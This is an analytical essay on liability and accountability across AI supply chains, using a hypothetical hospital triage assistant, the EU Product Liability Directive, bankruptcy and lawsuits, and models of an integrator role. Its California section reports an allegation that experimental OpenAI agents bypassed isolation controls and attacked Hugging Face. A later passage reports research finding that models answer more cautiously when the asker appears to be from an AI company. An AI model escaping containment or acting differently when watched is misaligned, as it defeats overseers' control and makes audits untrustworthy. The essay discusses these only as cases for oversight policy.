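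Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the lawsuits were one cause among several. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists the company's high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million and emphasises development costs.

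The company held an auction in December. According to its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the platform, including the AI models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

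The two bids come to a little over $52 million, which is close to the lowest estimate of the company's debts. Anyone with a new claim for compensation would have to share that money with the other creditors. New claimants probably could not seek compensation from the buyer either, because the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allowed.

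A family in that position would have a strong reason to sue a richer company further up the supply chain. Garcia's component claim offered a way to do that, but the comparison with firm B is imperfect. Character Technologies had its own model, and Google's role as a component supplier was an allegation, whereas nobody would dispute that firm A supplied firm B.

### What changes in the EU on 9 December

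The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If firm B put a hobbyist's free model into its assistant, the family could sue firm B but not the hobbyist. Only individuals can claim, for losses such as death, injury or damage to their own property. The hospital therefore could not use the directive to recover its own financial losses.

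| Issue | Rule in the directive | In the triage example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defective component | Its maker is liable if the product's manufacturer integrated it, or agreed to its integration, and it made the product defective; the manufacturer stays liable too | Firm A can be liable alongside firm B |
| Substantial modification | Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer | A company that retrained the assistant and resold it |
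| Several liable firms | The injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them | The family can choose whichever firm can pay |
| Evidence | If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets | Test results and records of the patient's rating |
| Recourse | A firm that has paid can pursue the other liable firms under national law | Firm B can try to recover money from firm A |

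The component rule applies however closely the supplier worked on the integration, so firm A would gain less by staying out of that work than it would in Florida. It would have a defence if the defect came from the design of firm B's assistant or from firm B's instructions. Somebody who modifies a product has a defence if the defect concerns a part that the modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a machine with a new motor, but retraining can affect all of a model's behaviour, so it may be almost useless to somebody who has fine-tuned a model.

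The outcome is less clear if the hospital retrains the assistant for its own patients. The hospital might then have put a modified product into service, but a public hospital could argue that it was not acting commercially.

A wrong rating alone would not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. An assistant that missed one heart attack in 10,000 might be as safe as people are entitled to expect. The family would have a better case if they could show that the assistant missed many more heart attacks in women than in men.

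The directive makes this easier in several ways. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The second presumption will help patients more once the AI Act's rules for triage systems apply in December 2027. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also get a presumption by showing that a defect or its causal role is likely. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects in updates within their control, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

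### One loss of €1 million

Suppose the woman with the aching back dies, and a court puts her family's loss at €1 million. In one version, a flaw in firm A's model made it ignore the last lines of long notes, including the nurse's mention of nausea. In the other, firm A's model was sound, but firm B fine-tuned it on records in which doctors had repeatedly missed heart attacks in women.

| | Flaw in firm A's model | Flaw from firm B's fine-tuning |
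| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owes the family | Firms A and B, each for up to €1 million but €1 million in total | Firm B |
| If firm B pays | It can seek a contribution from firm A; if a court puts 80 percent on firm A, firm B recovers €800,000 and bears €200,000 | Firm B bears €1 million |
| If firm B is bankrupt | The family can collect €1 million from firm A | The family may receive very little |

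The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, since national courts would decide the shares. Under the directive, the nurse's mistake does not reduce what firm B must pay. The family could sue the hospital separately under national negligence law, but could not collect twice for the same loss.

The family could sue firm B without knowing which version was true, because the finished assistant was defective in both. To recover anything from firm A, however, firm B would need to know. That could be very difficult, because firm B has no access to firm A's training data and its own fine-tuning has altered the model. The directive's disclosure rule applies between the injured person and the defendants, so firm B would have to rely on national court procedure or its agreement with firm A for evidence.

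As the bankruptcy row shows, joint liability does not help the family if firm B alone caused the defect and cannot pay. The family cannot collect from firm A, and the directive does not require firm B to carry insurance.

### Contracts that push the loss downstream

A contract between firm A and firm B cannot reduce what either owes the family under the directive, but it can affect how they divide the loss. Software suppliers commonly disclaim warranties and cap their liability, often at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. They may also require the customer to cover claims arising from its use of the software.

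Suppose firm B pays firm A €50,000 a year and their contract caps firm A's liability at that amount. If a court upholds the cap, firm B recovers €50,000 instead of €800,000 and bears €950,000 of a loss that was mostly firm A's fault. The family could avoid the cap by suing firm A directly, but firm A might then demand the money from firm B. The directive expressly recognises one kind of waiver, in which a manufacturer gives up its right of recourse against a small company that supplied defective software. That waiver is meant to protect small suppliers, but here the small company would probably be firm B, the customer.

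Model providers can argue that they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. A company that charges thousands of customers the same price has no good way to include the cost of one customer using the model on emergency patients. Deployers and fine-tuners can reply that they cannot inspect the model, so they insure a risk they cannot assess. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, from a Microsoft-funded project, supports both arguments. Developers know about a model's limitations but not how people will use it, while users know their own purpose but may be unaware of those limitations, sometimes because suppliers keep them confidential.

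Neither argument removes all responsibility. Blycha and colleagues point out that legal responsibility generally depends on whether somebody could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. Firm A could predict that a model sold to medical software companies would sometimes give dangerous medical answers, even if it could not have predicted this patient's case. Firm B cannot examine firm A's training, but it can count how many heart attacks the finished assistant misses.

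Courts have not settled on one party to blame. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada, which had deployed a chatbot, argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this. In the same year, a California court let a claim proceed against a software vendor, Workday, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software to screen job applicants.

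*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that regulators consider what each firm contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the regulated user primarily responsible. Firms could use the same criteria in a contract. Firm A could accept losses from flaws it knew about but did not disclose and from changes it did not announce, and firm B could accept losses from its fine-tuning and from inadequate testing. This would be fairer than a cap that applies regardless of cause. However, firm A has little reason to offer such terms to a small customer, and both firms would still need evidence of which flaw caused the loss.

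### Which risks companies disclose

Liability also affects which dangers companies tell investors about. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether those disclosures covered the harm that AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted both into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 of the incidents, they found filings from both before and after the incident.

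| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, which include errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to companies rather than harms to other people. They argue that public authorities could change this by holding companies to account, because the harms would then cost the companies money.

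The exact figures depend on the choice of categories. Counting any mention of harm from AI as disclosure lowered the share of incidents that companies had missed from 50 to 26 percent. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI.

The researchers also recorded who had provided and who had deployed each system, using the AI Act's definitions. Two AI models did the classification. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but only 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. It was therefore harder to tell from the records who had used a system than who had supplied it. One public database added to the confusion by listing hackers who had exploited Meta's AI system as deployers of it, alongside Meta.

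The headline figures combine providers and deployers, and cover only companies that file with the American regulator. These companies disclose system failures more often than any other harm, and a missed heart attack would be a system failure. But a small firm B or a public hospital might have no such filings.

### California's case against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a model provider responsible for harm to people who never bought anything from it. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state says about 700 AI agents attacked the platform over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI had been testing experimental models, which bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

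The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI has acknowledged the breach and said it was improving its isolation and monitoring.

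OpenAI both made the models and ran the tests, so no customer was involved and the usual argument about unforeseeable uses is weak here. The case will therefore reveal little about how to divide responsibility between a provider and a fine-tuner, but it could clarify what precautions a provider owes the public.

California is seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Even if each committed 1,000 violations, the penalties would total only $5 million. The state also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the alleged violations, and stop practices that the state says endanger the public. An order to change those practices could prevent further harm, which compensation alone would not do. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these requests by early December.

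### Paying before and paying after

NASA paid for most failures on the Saturn V through its cost-plus contracts, so it had a financial reason to prevent them. Through Marshall, it also had the right and the expertise to inspect its contractors' work. The rules in Florida and the EU assign the cost after someone is hurt.

The prospect of paying can still make a firm more careful. Suppose the triage assistant has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a €1 million loss, and firm B would have to pay all of it. The expected cost is €10,000 a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount on a test that removed the risk. But if firm B owned only €200,000, it could lose no more than that. Its expected cost would be €2,000 a year, and an €8,000 test would no longer seem worthwhile. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

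Insurance could restore some of the incentive if the insurer inspected firm B's testing and charged more for poor work. Joint liability could give firm A a similar reason to check on firm B, but only where firm A might have to share the loss. Neither insurance nor joint liability gives firm A or the insurer a right to see firm B's tests before the hospital starts using the assistant, so they would have to secure that right by contract.

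## A triage assistant built by three parties: who could be the integrator

Marshall had the right to see its contractors' tests, refuse design changes and decide when a part was ready. Nobody has such powers over the makers of the triage assistant. Firm A, firm B and the hospital could sign an agreement that gives an integrator these powers, but they would first have to settle who does which job.

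### Dividing the work

One approach is to give each safety task to whoever can carry it out. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to take on a risk-management task if they have the information or capability to do it, or much more of either than others in the supply chain. The advice extends to organisations with the opportunity to develop the capability, so a hospital following it could not decline a task merely because it had never hired anyone to do it.

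BSA, a lobby group for software companies, starts from a similar idea. Its *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* sorts companies into developers, integrators and deployers according to what each usually knows. A developer knows how it built a model but generally not how others use it. An integrator, in BSA's sense, builds someone else's model into an application. It knows what it changed but has little insight into how the developer made the model or what the deployer does with it. A deployer knows how it uses the model but not how the developer trained it. BSA wants laws to follow these roles so that companies do not face obligations for things outside their control.

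Firm B is already an integrator by BSA's definition, but nobody has asked it to answer for the whole assistant. If each company answers only for what it can see, nobody answers for a fault that arises between them. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety engineers treat safety as a property of the whole system because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. The table below therefore separates doing a task from approving it and answering for it.

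| Task | Who performs it | Who approves it | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis (listing how the assistant could hurt patients) | Firm B, with the hospital's doctors and nurses | Integrator | Integrator |
| Base-model testing | Firm A | Integrator, for use in triage only | Firm A |
| Testing after fine-tuning | Firm B | Integrator | Firm B |
| Testing the whole assistant with the hospital's software and settings | Firm B and the hospital | Integrator | Integrator |
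| Change approval | Whoever wants the change describes it; firm B and the hospital test it | Integrator, after hearing all three parties | Integrator |
| Monitoring | The hospital reports what patients turned out to have; firm B compares this with the ratings | Integrator sets the alarm level | Firm B |
| Incident response | Each party investigates its own part | Integrator decides when the case is closed | Integrator |
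| Shutdown | Hospital | Nobody before a shutdown; the integrator before a restart | Hospital |

The last column covers accountability, not liability. The agreement would leave legal duties where they are, so firm B would still be the assistant's provider under the EU AI Act. A separate integrator would approve most of the others' work, much as Marshall's working group decided when a contractor's task was finished. The exception is shutdown, because a hospital that sees a dangerous pattern should not have to wait for permission.

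In the 58 documents on AI audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed, it was generally unclear who led an audit and who was responsible for its result when several parties took part. Nearly two-thirds of the documents described several roles sharing the work, with an average of three auditor roles per document. Fewer than half used the word "auditor".

The nurse at the front desk does not appear in the last column either, although she makes the final decision about each patient. She can overrule individual ratings but cannot correct a model that underrates one in ten patients with chest pain. Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, argues that people who oversee an AI system without enough time, training or authority become liable by default but have little control. He recommends mapping responsibility to what each person can actually change.

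### An update that makes chest pain seem less urgent

In an invented example, firm A also offers its model as a consumer chatbot, and users complain that it tells them to go to hospital for every small pain. Firm A trains the next version to be less alarming. Most of its customers would welcome the change.

Firm A sends firm B a description of the update. Firm B repeats its fine-tuning on the new version, then tests the old and new assistants on the records of 5,000 past patients, which it had kept out of the training data. Of these patients, 300 had chest pain.

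| | Current version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong ratings among all 5,000 patients | 400 (8%) | 350 (7%) |
| Ratings that were too low among the 300 with chest pain | 3 (1%) | 18 (6%) |

The integrator refuses the update because it exceeds the agreement's separate limit of 2 percent for chest pain. Firm B would have adopted it if it had looked only at the total. The hospital keeps the current version, which firm A has agreed to maintain. Firm A explains what it changed in training, and firm B tries again with more chest-pain cases. Nobody has been careless, and firm A's change may be an improvement for its chatbot users.

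Suppose firm A replaces the model without telling anyone. The hospital treats 200 emergency patients a day, of whom 12 have chest pain, or 84 a week. In an average week, the assistant would underrate fewer than one of those 84 at the old error rate and about five at the new one. If the integrator has set the alarm to go off at four underrated patients in a week, it has about a 75 percent chance of going off in the first week. With the old model, it would go off by chance about once every two years.

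The hospital then stops using the assistant, and its nurses go back to sorting patients themselves. The integrator collects the records from all three parties, finds that firm A changed the model, and refuses to allow a restart until firm A restores the old version. By then, five people have probably been rated too low. Monitoring limits the harm but does not prevent it, and it works only if the hospital quickly learns what was wrong with each patient. The hospital may never find out if someone it sent home has a heart attack elsewhere.

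The table shows who answers for what, even though several parties contributed. Firm A has to explain why it changed the model without notice. If the hospital had failed to report outcomes, it would have to explain why. If the integrator had seen the chest-pain results and approved the update anyway, it would have to answer for that, however good the rest of its work had been.

### Who could take the job

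Firm B would probably become the integrator by default, because it assembles and sells the product. It would then resemble the single prime contractor that the Air Force used for some weapons, except that firm A is much larger than firm B and would have little reason to obey it. Firm B would also be approving its own fine-tuning. The table compares the alternatives.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Authority | Independence | Resources |
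| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Knows its patients and staff, but not the model | Over firm B, through its contract | Fairly good | Poor |
| Firm A | Knows the base model, but not triage | Over the base model | Poor | Very good |
| Independent assurance body | Depends on its experts and their access | Only what the agreement gives it | Depends on who hires and pays it | Limited by a shortage of experts |
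| Regulator | Broad, but seldom specific to one product | Strong, but mostly for serious problems | Good | Spread over a whole market |
| Large public buyer | Good if it hires engineers | Strong, through its contracts | Fairly good | Good |

Of the three organisations, the hospital, as the deployer, has the best claim to be the integrator. BSA considers deployers best placed to judge whether they are using a system as intended, to arrange human oversight and to deal with complaints. The hospital can also refuse to buy the assistant or switch it off. Its interests are close to its patients', although it may hope the assistant will save money on staff.

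The hospital lacks knowledge of the models. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) is about military AI, but its description of the job applies here. It uses "integrators" for the people who fit a system into an existing organisation. They work between developers and users and need to understand both. The few who have worked in more than one of these groups are usually very experienced, and an ordinary hospital would struggle to hire them.

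Even a large company can find its suppliers hard to examine. Davis and colleagues describe an audit of AI development at the drug company AstraZeneca, which got data and models from outside partners. The audit examined how relying on those partners limited what the company and its auditors could check. A hospital that buys a finished assistant from firm B and has no contract with firm A would be in a weaker position.

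### The model provider

Firm A has the engineers and money the hospital lacks, and it can compare versions of its model in ways nobody else can. But it knows little about what happens in an emergency department, and its experience is probably in testing models by themselves. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI apply to the model and only 3 percent to the full system.

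The conflict of interest is more serious. As integrator, firm A would decide whether its own update was safe enough for the hospital, much as Boeing had to judge a rocket that included its own first stage. A company can treat success elsewhere as proof. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing more recently added a subsystem to its 737 MAX 8 airliner and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner in important ways that pilots did not know about. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

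Firm A could make a similar argument. Its model might already work well in a dozen other medical products, and if the firm wanted to release an update quickly, it would be tempted to count that as evidence that the model would work for triage. An outsider would be more likely to ask how those products differed from the triage assistant.

### An independent assurance body

Six large AI companies have promised to hire outsiders to check their work. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later announcements list under SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four layers:

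- controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulations, though Trump called it morally binding. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore start before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that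 the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit scope that left out a major risk. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter rules about who is qualified. But Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that AI companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

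In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang (2025) studied promises that companies made in 2023 and recommended addressing vague commitments and the complexity of AI supply chains.

The supply chain matters most in the triage example. If firm A were one of the six signatories, an auditor would examine its controls for risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not for the risk that the assistant underrates chest pain. The auditor would have no reason to visit firm B or the hospital, because neither has signed anything. The auditor could also report a problem but not order a repair.

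Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an arrangement closer to Marshall's offices in its contractors' plants. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies to verify whether the companies are slowing development as promised. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

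Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who co-wrote *Integrators at war* and says he has audited about 30 AI companies, called the plan "extremely naive". He told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff become their friends and find it hard to criticise them. Marshall's resident managers faced the same temptation, but they worked for the customer and could act on its behalf. Chiodo also objected to letting Anthropic decide what to remove. A neutral third party could review each removal, though it would need to understand the material.

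An auditor's presence can change what the model does. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor of the triage assistant would therefore need tests that looked exactly like a nurse's ordinary requests.

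A body that served the whole industry would depend less on any one client. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating one to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Like the auditors under the accord, this body would test models, and somebody else would still have to test the products built on them.

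An assurance body could become the integrator if the hospital hired it and the agreement let it refuse changes. Ramo-Wooldridge had that kind of authority over the Air Force's missile contractors. But the hospital would still need someone on staff to check the assurance body's work and supply information about patients. For most hospitals, an outside auditor is probably more useful checking the integrator than serving as one.

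### A regulator or a large public buyer

A regulator does not sell AI or need the hospital's business. It can force a company to cooperate, which no auditor can do without a contract. But it has to supervise thousands of products and would need far more staff to review every ordinary update.

A regulator also has a reason to avoid being the integrator. If it had approved the update that underrated chest pain, it would later have to investigate its own decision. It could more usefully require every high-risk product to have a named integrator, check that the integrator had enough access and staff, and step in when a supplier refused to cooperate.

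The closest equivalent to Marshall is a large public buyer, such as a national health service. It pays for the assistant, so it can require access and the right to approve changes as conditions of the purchase. It can employ engineers to work for many hospitals. It doesn't compete with firm A or firm B, although it might be reluctant to admit that an expensive system had failed. Marshall was in much the same position, since its engineers answered to an agency that badly wanted to reach the Moon.

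### Objections to central control

A model provider may have too many customers to discuss each update with all of them. If firm A had 5,000 business customers and spent ten hours with each, one update would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of one person's work. Firm A could instead write one detailed description for everybody, while fixed versions let each product's integrator decide when to adopt the update. The items in an AI interface document would be similar for many customers, so firm A would need to do most of the work only once.

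A weakness of this arrangement is that an integrator who looks after one product may not notice the same fault in hundreds of others. Moreira Tomei and colleagues warn that shared base models could cause failures across several industries at once. Someone would have to collect incident reports from all the integrators, and a regulator or industry body would be better placed to do this than any one hospital.

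Hospitals also lack engineers. If a hospital pays €200,000 a year for the assistant and follows NASA's 10 percent rule, it has €20,000 for expertise, which would buy a few weeks of an engineer's time. Fifty hospitals together would have €1 million, enough for a team of perhaps eight. Sharing a team would reduce the cost because it could test the model once for all of them, but each hospital would still need someone on site to check its own software and settings.

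Secrecy is a harder problem because firm A and firm B may be competitors. A provider that also sells medical products would gain from seeing firm B's patient cases. North American and the other stage contractors had the same worry about sharing information with General Electric. For most decisions, though, the integrator needs test results, version numbers and known faults, not the model's weights or full training data. A trusted third party could examine anything more sensitive, as Schnurr suggests for supplier agreements.

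Sharing more documents would not necessarily help. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because auditors mostly need access to people. Marshall's engineers learned a great deal by talking to contractors' staff. A supplier agreement could name the engineers whom the integrator may question, which would also reveal less than handing over every file. But staff may be guarded if a lawyer could later use their answers in court.

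Central approval also causes delays, which can hurt patients. In the example above, the new version made fewer mistakes overall. If the integrator took the fifteen working days that NASA's 1969 procedure allowed, the hospital would see 4,200 patients in those three weeks. The old version would give about 42 more patients a wrong rating, but it would underrate about 13 fewer patients with chest pain. The second number probably matters more, because missing a heart attack is worse than, say, seeing someone with a sprained ankle too early. With different numbers, waiting could do more harm than approving the update, so the integrator should have to give reasons for delaying an update as well as for approving one.

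A powerful integrator could also give the other firms an excuse. Firm A might say that the integrator approved its model, and firm B might stop looking for faults that it expects the integrator to catch. Phillips had seen something similar at North American, whose managers waited for NASA to direct them. The responsibility table partly addresses this problem because the integrator's approval does not change who answers for the tests, so firm A would still have to explain any false results it reported.

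The integrator can also make mistakes, and its central position makes them worse. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the seals in its booster rockets might fail, according to Kroll and colleagues. Marshall was the NASA centre in charge of those boosters. Publishing the integrator's decisions and reasons, and allowing staff at firm A, firm B or the hospital to take concerns to someone outside the integrator's organisation, would make such failures easier to detect.

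### Where one buyer is strong enough

Military buyers have the most power over their suppliers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe the US military as the world's largest single customer, with an annual budget of $916 billion, and report that its purchasing rules influence companies far beyond the United States. One scheme sets three levels of cybersecurity for contractors and checks that they comply. Complying with these rules costs money, which can keep smaller companies out of the market, so a hospital buyer that copied them without adjustment might exclude firms like firm B.

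Buying power does not guarantee that anyone integrates the parts. Müller and colleagues note that the summary of NATO's AI strategy repeatedly discusses developing and using AI but mentions integration only in connection with interoperability. They also discuss the American officials who used the messaging app Signal to plan strikes in Yemen in 2025. One official had the wrong number stored in his phone, so a journalist ended up in the group. The encryption worked, but no integrator had considered whether an ordinary phone and a public app were suitable for the purpose.

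Another problem in defence is that the integrator has no reliable way to count the system's mistakes. Müller and colleagues point out that if an AI system advises a government to start a war, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. Triage mostly avoids this problem because a hospital usually learns within hours or days whether a patient had a heart attack.

A national health service has both this evidence and a strong position as a buyer. England's National Health Service (NHS) already has separate safety standards for the manufacturers of health software (DCB0129) and for the organisations that use it (DCB0160). However, Cockburn cites research that found only 25.6 percent of the digital health technologies in use in NHS organisations were fully assured. The NHS could refuse to buy from companies that ignore its standards, but it does not appear to do so consistently.

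The health service's power over firm A may also be limited. NASA was the only customer for the Saturn V, whereas even a national health service might provide only a small part of a model provider's income. Firm A could decide medical customers were not worth the trouble and refuse to keep old versions or answer questions. The service could then insist that firm B use another company's model, but only if several providers offered suitable ones.

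Consumer markets have no comparable buyer. Someone with chest pain may ask a chatbot on their phone whether to call an ambulance, but they cannot demand test results or hold up a change. If one company made both the model and the app, it is the integrator by default, and no outsider approves its updates. If a small developer built the app on somebody else's model, there may be no integrator.

Large private companies could do part of the integrator's job. Moreira Tomei and colleagues cite Apple and Walmart, whose purchasing rules affect their suppliers' working conditions and product quality. A company that runs an app store could similarly require evidence from tests of the whole product before accepting a medical chatbot. But it might sell a competing chatbot or earn a commission from the apps it accepts, so somebody else would have to check its decisions.

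Users would otherwise depend on regulators before an accident and on legal claims afterwards. Cockburn suggests specialised bodies for people harmed by AI systems, similar to employment tribunals. They would have technical experts and the power to demand documents, and could order a company to correct a system or stop using it. Such a body could get the evidence that a hospital's integrator would have collected from the start, but only after someone had been hurt and brought a claim.
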